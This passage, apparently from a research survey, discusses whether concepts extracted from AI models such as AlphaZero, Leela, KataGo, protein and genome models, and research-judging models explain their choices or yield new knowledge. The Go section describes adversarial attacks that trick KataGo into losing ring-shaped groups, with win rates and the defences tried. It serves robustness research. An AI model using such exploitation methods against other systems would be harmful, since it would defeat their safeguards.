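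Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness rose from 0.36 for GPT-4o alone to 0.60 with the concepts, about the same as the 0.62 for comments written by people. Most of the improvement came from fewer basic errors. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or pieces that weren't there fell from 46% to 20%, perhaps partly because the prompt also listed the attacks on the board. The share that misunderstood a long-term advantage was 28% both with and without the concepts. Explanations would be most valuable here, because many of AlphaZero's concepts seem to involve long-term advantages.

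A convincing comment can still be false. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) split comments into small claims and checked them with an engine and other chess tools. For example, "the queen moves to the centre and attacks the bishop" contains two claims that can be checked separately. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong without the tools and 9.2% wrong with them. The best system covered only 58% of the ideas that expert commentators had mentioned.

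Hebbar and colleagues also tested an automatic judge designed by Kim and colleagues, in which a language model grades comments with help from an engine. They selected 451 comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and the judge still gave a third of them high marks for relevance. It gave high marks to 96.9% of GPT-5.4's unaided comments overall, and to the same share of those that were mostly false. Checking claims one by one is safer, but Hebbar and colleagues' checker missed 21% of a set of errors that four players had all confidently identified. The checker also skips purely strategic claims, because no tool can check them.

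Another test is whether an explanation helps someone play. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave a language model Stockfish's best moves in a puzzle, along with the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn, and asked it to write a plan. A player then followed the plan. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score was Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position.

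A written plan raised the score of OpenAI's model o3 from 0.622 to 0.813; perfect play would have scored 0.877. With a list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", o3 scored 0.611, although the list did help a weaker model. The name of a concept does not specify which move to make. On a different set of puzzles, 30 students scored 0.437 without help, 0.513 with plans written by o3 and 0.531 with plans from a chess book. In contrast, o3 did better with its own plans than with the book's. Researchers who test explanations only on language models may therefore choose the wrong ones for people.

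Press and Golubev adapted both of these methods to their own test, using Fable 5. Probe-guided commentary scored 5.1% and the plans scored 2.4% to 2.8%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp. The comparison favors BinProp, because a language model first had to translate the other methods' texts into Python functions, and any text that failed this step scored zero. BinProp's motifs were functions from the start. Cui and colleagues' plans are also meant to name the moves for one puzzle, so they can be very useful to someone playing it without teaching an idea that applies to other positions.

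In all these studies, one system chooses the move and another explains it. *QUEEN*, the model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), does both, but a model that explains its own moves can still give a reason that did not affect its choice.

### New words for machine concepts

All of these explanations use existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new ones. It cites move 37 and the grandmaster study, which Been Kim co-wrote, as signs that machines have concepts people lack. A new word would let people refer to such a concept briefly and combine it with other words. It would also discourage them from assuming they already understand the concept. For example, researchers once found an activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment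 neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new label would have reminded people that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be able to replace a missing term, but they ask readers to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument for short labels once people know what they refer to, but the example doesn't show how people would learn the meaning. Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

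Their experiments use language models, not game-playing networks. The researchers add a new word to a model and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it, until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. Most of the new words convey a human concept to the model, such as a required length. One is meant to convey a concept from the model to people, and stands for whatever Gemma, an open Google model, rates as a good answer. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word therefore had some effect, but it mainly revealed that Gemma rates effusive language highly.

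Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a small version of Gemma what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short, flattering and wrong answers. To check an explanation, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured

(result − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result),

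which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the answers match the training examples. The new words themselves averaged 92%. Longer explanations, which a stronger model had condensed from Gemma's replies, averaged 83%, and the first one-word synonym that Gemma gave averaged 25%. The explanations did not always work. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the explanation reached only 32%, compared with 103% for the word.

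Gemma suggested a strange synonym, "lack", for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. No person would guess that "lack" means "brief". An explanation can therefore pass a test on machines and still mean nothing to people, which is a more extreme version of what Cui and colleagues found with chess plans.

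The researchers could recognise a bad explanation in these tests only because they had chosen the concepts themselves. The closest they came to an unknown concept was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that people cannot easily see. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained this word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. People could therefore use the word to request the property, but it did not help them recognise it themselves.

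AlphaZero does not take words as input, so this technique would not work on it directly. People could still coin a term for one of its concepts and teach the term with prototypes. To test the term, two players could learn it separately and then mark which new positions it applies to. If their choices matched each other and the concept vector, the term would have a shared meaning, even if neither player could define it.

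## Do the extracted concepts explain why the network chose its move?

In one of the prototypes described earlier, AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 instead of continuing its attack. Someone might explain the move by pointing to a concept vector for regrouping pieces across the whole board. That explanation could mean any of three things:

- The concept can be read from the network: positions that have it score higher along some direction in the activations.
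- The concept affects the output: changing the activations along that direction changes the policy or the value.
- The concept accounts for this choice: without it, AlphaZero would have played something else here.

An explanation of a move is faithful only if it names what actually produced the choice. Probes are evidence only that a concept can be read from the network's activations. To test whether the concept produced the move, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes. This test can mislead when two reasons are each sufficient for the move, because removing either one alone leaves the choice unchanged.

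### Amplifying a concept

To find out whether AlphaZero uses the concepts in its activations, Schut and colleagues pushed a layer's activations z towards a concept vector v and recorded which move the policy then ranked first. They call this concept amplification. The new activations are

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction ‖z‖/‖v‖ stretches v to the same length as z. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the original activations give way, and β sets the size of the push. For example, take z = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and v = (0, 0, 2). With α = 0.1 and β = 1, z′ is (2.7, 3.6, 0.5).

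In practice β = 0.01 worked best, which limits the push to 1% of the length of z. A push this small can still change a few activations noticeably if it is concentrated on them, because in a layer of 16,384 activations, a typical activation is only 1/128 of the length of z.

The test used the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each strategic theme and lists the moves that count as solutions. Schut and colleagues counted how often the policy's first choice was a solution, with and without amplifying the theme's vector. They would report a rise from 50 solved puzzles to 55 as a gain of 10%. Amplification could raise the number of solved puzzles, and the gains were largest for the vectors that had fitted held-out positions best.

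This is evidence that the concepts affect the output. The formula also shrinks the original activations, which could change moves on its own. But the shrinkage is the same for good and bad vectors, so it cannot explain why the good ones gained more. The themes with better vectors may still have been easier to improve for some other reason.

Amplification says much less about any particular choice. A drug that raises a patient's temperature can cause a fever, but it may have had nothing to do with the fever the patient had yesterday. The results also concern themes that people had already labelled, and not the unnamed concepts that the grandmasters studied. For those, a more direct test would remove the concept from a prototype's activations by computing

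z − ((z·v)/‖v‖²)v,

which leaves a score of zero along v. If AlphaZero's preferred move then changed, and removing random directions of similar size left it alone, the concept would have a good claim to account for that move.

### Look-ahead inside the network

Researchers have come closer to explaining individual choices in Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether its network works out future moves without tree search. The version they studied is a 15-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time.

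They took 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second version with a small change, such as one piece added or removed, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed puzzle into the run on the original, and let the network finish. If the correct move became less likely, the overwritten activations must have held information that the network needed.

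The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Overwriting it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, 61 squares remain. Overwriting the most influential of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% only to 37%.

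Jenner and colleagues also found a connection in layer 12, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Because these interventions work on single positions, a researcher can test whether the network's choice of this knight sacrifice depends on its activations for h4. Showing that it does would come close to explaining the move. But Jenner and colleagues found a calculation about particular moves, which nobody could teach to a player as an idea for other positions. They also chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

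Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Overwriting the square of the fifth move also lowered the probability of the correct first move in most types of puzzle, and there were weak signs of look-ahead to the seventh move. The effect depended heavily on the pattern of moves. It was strong when the opponent twice in a row captured on the square the player had just moved to, and the fifth move then went to a new square. It nearly vanished when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

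Cruz also examined puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests the network compares alternatives. Cruz could not determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Finding the right move and playing another

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025 and later revised, shows that Leela's network often doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports. The researchers passed the activations from each intermediate layer straight to the policy output, to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. In many puzzles the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but no longer did at the final one. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten"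 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. As before, cutting the connection in layer 12 made the correct move much less likely in over a tenth of them, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

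Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. They measured how much each layer's favoured moves would change terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and found that the late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference caused the errors, they pushed the activations at layer 13 in the direction that gives the opponent's threats less weight. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

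This is good evidence that a nameable concept can decide individual moves, because changing the concept's weight changed the network's choice in each recovered puzzle. But the safety explanation is probably too simple. The same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore suppressed answers. It may make the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice.

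Extracting concepts near the output, as Schut and colleagues did, only partly protects against this kind of error. Leela still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before the last step of its last layer. A concept can therefore favour one move through almost the whole network, even though the network finally chooses another.

### What the search contributes

All of these tests examined a network without its tree search. In Go, search can turn a strong player into a superhuman one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the best KataGo network of the time played like a top-100 European player without search. With a search of 4,096 simulations per move, it was much stronger than any human.

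Search also solves most of Leela's forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training games, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. With enough simulations, the full program finds these solutions, although the final layer's preference slows it down.

Schut and colleagues' amplification test measured only AlphaZero's policy, so it would not detect a concept's effect on the move through the network's value estimates. Suppose the policy gives 50% to a rook capture and 15% to a queen retreat, but after 800 simulations the retreat has 500 visits. Amplifying a concept might raise the 15% to 20%, which would show some influence on the policy. But the retreat won because the search reached better positions after it than after the capture. The concept might also have contributed there, by raising the network's value for those later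 positions.

A concept vector is a fixed list of weights, so it cannot contain the result of a calculation about one position. In the puzzle with 9.Bg5, a vector might respond to weaknesses near Black's king, but AlphaZero has to search to establish that the queen sacrifice works.

Schut and colleagues fit their vectors to continuations that the search has already ranked, so a vector may mark something that good continuations have in common without being the reason the search ranked them higher. For each prototype, researchers could record whether AlphaZero's move was the network's top choice before any search. If it was, a concept in the network might explain the choice; otherwise, the explanation would also have to include the continuation that changed the ranking.

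### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays without search. It tested whether concepts that can be read from the network in standard chess can still be read in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions. The strategic ideas still apply in Chess960, but memorised openings do not.

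The researchers took six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, and experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with the same themes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of sparse concept vectors fitted on standard chess.

| Theme | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
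| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |

Accuracy fell for every theme. The paper's summary gives the drops as 10–20%, but in its results they range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across all three probing methods. The paper attributes the drops to the network having memorised patterns without understanding the concepts. The probes could equally be the cause. A probe fitted on standard games may rely on the pawn formations that usually accompany a knight outpost, and those clues are less reliable when the pieces start elsewhere. The network does play much worse at Chess960, so something in it fails to carry over, but the probes cannot show that the failure lies in these six concepts.

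Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 80–85% for the clearest themes in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, whereas in AlphaZero most concepts stayed readable to the end of the network. The decline might mean that the later layers stop using the themes, or that they store them in a form these probes read badly, as Pálsson and Björnsson found with their compressed chess positions. The researchers did not alter any activations, so their results show only whether the concepts can be read.

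### A basic concept that Go programs get wrong

Go provides a clearer case of a strong program with a faulty concept. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, so good play depends on judging which groups are safe. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

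The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones.

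Suppose a probe had found a direction in KataGo's activations for "this group is safe". The probe might have scored very well on ordinary games, and changing the activations along that direction might have changed KataGo's moves. The direction might even have given a faithful explanation of why KataGo played elsewhere while its ring of stones was in danger, but KataGo would still have been wrong about the group. More search helps only somewhat, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

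Wang and colleagues found traces of the problem inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a small part of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same part. But the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the attacker had exposed the weakness.

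KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker then stopped winning, but new attackers succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

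| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender, but only 4% when the defender had 4,096 simulations.

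Still, each defender learned to stop the rings it had faced and remained vulnerable to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. The transformer also lost, which suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Another possible cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its blind spots. That would matter for AlphaZero too, although Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their attack isn't direct evidence about chess.

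The weakness may persist. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) quotes Ke Jie, the winner of eight world titles, as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way, even after giving them nine handicap stones. This is weaker evidence than Tseng and colleagues' tests, because Ke was speaking on a livestream and the report does not name the program versions, but the method and the nine stones match what Wang and colleagues described.

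## Has the approach produced new knowledge outside games?

Researchers who extract concepts from models trained on scientific data have so far mostly recovered biology that experts already knew. The best candidate for a new finding is a signal of Alzheimer's disease in blood, and the evidence for it includes an independent test on only 25 people. Like KataGo, these models can rely on a concept that is wrong, so researchers still have to check whether the concepts they extract are true of proteins, genomes or patients.

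### Using a model as a microscope

AI safety researchers call the idea of learning about the world by inspecting a trained model "microscope AI". Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw the idea. People would train a model to predict data, inspect the model to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to what the program has learned about languages instead of producing translations.

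Such a model would take no actions of its own, which makes it attractive for safety. Olah thought it unlikely to compete with AI agents, though, and had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model before its release. He also guessed that the concepts inside networks become clearer as the networks improve to about human level, then turn "quite alien" beyond it. If he is right, the concepts that people could learn most from would also be the hardest to understand.

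Biologists have also adopted the idea. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe the aim as "studying the model to study the biology". Biology is a good field in which to try it because people cannot tell what a DNA or protein sequence does just by reading it, but they can often find out in a laboratory.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

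Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which Poupart also tried on chess. They address a common problem, which is that a single activation in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a constant list of numbers, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i for this input. The dictionary contains many more features than the layer has activations, but only a few features are active at a time.

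The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and a decoder uses them to rebuild x. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ(x)|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second makes it costly to use many features. Other versions keep the largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a total strength of 2.8. They also equal 2 times the third direction, with a total strength of 2. The penalty is lower for the second description, so the autoencoder represents the activations with one active feature, where someone looking at the raw activations would see two.

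Schut and colleagues' chess method starts from a choice between two continuations. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice and no labels, but it produces thousands of features, most of them unrelated to any given decision. Researchers then have to work out which features affect the output they care about and what those features mean. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model that predicts protein structures, notes that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than linear probes but offer a way to find new concepts.

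### Features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the protein model ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden ones. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, turning the 320 activations for each amino acid into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

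Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 of the original activations. These counts overstate the difference, because there are 32 times as many features as activations. About 25% of the features matched, compared with 14% of the activations. The range of annotations is stronger evidence of the features' advantage, since they covered up to 143 different annotations, compared with only 15 for the activations. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and repeated the analysis, no features matched, so the result depends on what the model had learned.

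Fewer than 20% of the features across the layers match Swiss-Prot labels. Any new biology would probably be among the rest, where it is harder to tell a discovery from noise. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. This shows that many of the descriptions are accurate, but an accurately described feature can still have no biological importance.

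Simon and Zou could check a few features against the biology. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes. It responded strongly to a protein that has no such label in Swiss-Prot. This exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, already recorded the pattern in that protein. Another feature suggested where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou found no existing record of those sites and say the suggestion needs further validation.

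Laboratory measurements provide a stronger check. Biologists can make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with such measurements, which were not used to train the autoencoders. Proteins had lost more function when a mutation stopped a feature from activating at more positions.

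Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used measurements of how stably 412 protein domains (self-contained parts of proteins) fold. They chose 1,404 features using 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.61 on the test domains. ESM-2 without this selection reached 0.43 on the full set. These results show that the chosen features carry information about stability, but they tested the use of these features for designing more stable proteins only on a computer.

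Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used a much larger protein model and 16,384 features that GPT-5 had described. A simple classifier using the features and their strengths assigned 85.6% of test enzymes to the right one of 161 classes, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, the standard tool, which looks for similar known proteins. To simulate discovering a new kind of enzyme, Hu and colleagues also removed one class at a time from the training data. The classifier then put 47.7% of the enzymes from the removed classes in the right one of seven broad groups, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing.

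All of these enzymes had known functions, and the most informative features described familiar chemistry. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but they found them by searching existing database entries for keywords, not by using the features. These proteins still need to be tested experimentally. So do the hypotheses of Adams and colleagues, who suggest that features with no known function may reflect unknown mechanisms.

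### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes working with the institute to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's layer 26. They found features for protein-coding DNA, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches, and for common shapes in the resulting proteins. Biologists already had names for all of these, and the researchers used existing annotations to identify the features.

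One feature responds to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, close to the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to recognise viral DNA. The best existing tool scored about 0.79. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. It does track something real, but the existing tool is still better for finding prophages.

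Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the reference annotations. At least two models flagged each of 305 candidate regions. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 22 likely to be viral and 92 possibly viral. Most of the others showed only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, so even regions flagged by several models still need to be checked by a person.

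Evo 2's laboratory successes do not validate the features extracted from it. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that 16 of 285 virus genomes designed with the model produced working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had trained Evo 2 further on similar viruses and then used it to generate new DNA. The result shows that the model can produce working sequences, but not that anyone understands how it does so.

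### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes closest to a new finding. It concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente built and trained on human DNA sequences and methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

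Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation. Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades, so they did not show which one the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

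Goodfire then built classifiers without using Pleiades' activations. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible predictors. It kept the 11 selected consistently across resamples of the training data and built a simple weighted-sum classifier from them. It did the same with measures of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, and tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study.

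| What the classifier used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. Fragment length did better than guessing, though perhaps only slightly. The intervals for length and methylation overlap substantially, and 25 people are too few to show that length is the better signal.

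Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for tumours, but Goodfire claims that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. If so, the finding is a new use for a known measurement, which could still be valuable to patients but is far from an alien concept.

Goodfire also acknowledges that length may be predictive because of how researchers collected the data rather than because of the disease. The second study differed from the first in the age of its participants, the method of diagnosis and possibly the handling of samples. A quirk found only in the Oxford samples would therefore be unlikely to help prediction in the second study, although a bias common to both studies could. On a Parkinson's dataset, the combined classifier scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that transfers badly to new data would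 give the same result.

Researchers could have tried fragment length without looking inside the model, since it was already in use for cancer. The features gave them a reason to try it early. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test particular ones experimentally. A fair measure of the features' contribution would be how many fruitless tests they avoided, compared with simply screening every measurement that cancer researchers use. Goodfire made no such comparison. Validation in larger groups of patients was under way when it published the results.

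### A test that does not depend on the model

The grandmaster study scored players against AlphaZero's moves, so a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have gained marks for it. In the final test of fragment length, the idea of what to measure came from Pleiades, but the lengths came from blood samples and the diagnoses came from doctors who had never seen its output. If the lengths had been unrelated to the diagnoses, the classifier would probably have scored close to 0.5. The mutation experiments were also independent of the model, because what ESM-2 has learned about a protein does not affect whether the protein works.

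This kind of test requires a pattern that people can measure without the network, and outcomes that weren't used to train the model or select the pattern. It shows whether the pattern holds in the world, but not that the model relied on it. Goodfire had to use gradient attribution to show that. An overseer needs both, because even a true pattern gives no reason to trust a recommendation if it played no part in producing it.

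Suppose researchers found that a research-value model gives higher scores to projects whose first experiment could rule out the main hypothesis. To test whether this property predicts better results, they could ask people who have not seen the scores to mark which completed projects had it, then compare the results of projects with and without it. The model could not have been trained on these projects, and the record of their results would have to come from a source independent of the model. High scores from the model would not be evidence, because the researchers found the pattern in those scores.

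## How would the method be applied to a model that judges research?

Researchers have trained models to predict which of two ideas will work better and which of two papers will attract more citations. No published study appears to have extracted concepts from such a model. Most steps of the AlphaZero procedure could plausibly be adapted to research proposals, but some of its rules don't work for a model that only chooses between two options.

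### Models that already judge research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to predict which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. They took both ideas in each pair from the same conference paper, so the two shared a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and a set of tests. The better idea was the one that won on more of the tests. The model's input described the ideas without their results, and a search program added summaries of relevant earlier papers. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ends.

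The system judged 77% of the test pairs correctly. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in language research and had five of them vote on each of 45 harder pairs. The majority vote was correct on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%), which is promising, but seven pairs is a small margin. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was correct on 21, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

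When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. The more accurate version gives no reasons, and they call it a black box.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used citations as the training signal. It built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has significantly more citations. The model, Scientific Judge, receives the two titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. Training rewarded it for picking the one with more citations.

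The best version of Scientific Judge picked correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and in 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers published after those it was trained on. A pick counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. Training also improved accuracy on pairs matched by author and institution, or by topic, so the model has probably learned more than which names and subjects attract citations. The main tests compare Scientific Judge with other models, not with human experts. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%.

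Other researchers have used different signals. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas after fine-tuning on public leaderboard results. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes learning from where papers were published and how prestigious the journals were. Each signal is a different definition of value, so a concept extracted from a model trained on citations would at best explain what gets cited.

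General-purpose models are still poor judges of AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nobody had trained these models for the task, and the test measures agreement with experts, not how the projects turned out. Still, a model that does worse than experts is a poor choice for finding concepts that experts lack.

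### What researchers have found inside similar models

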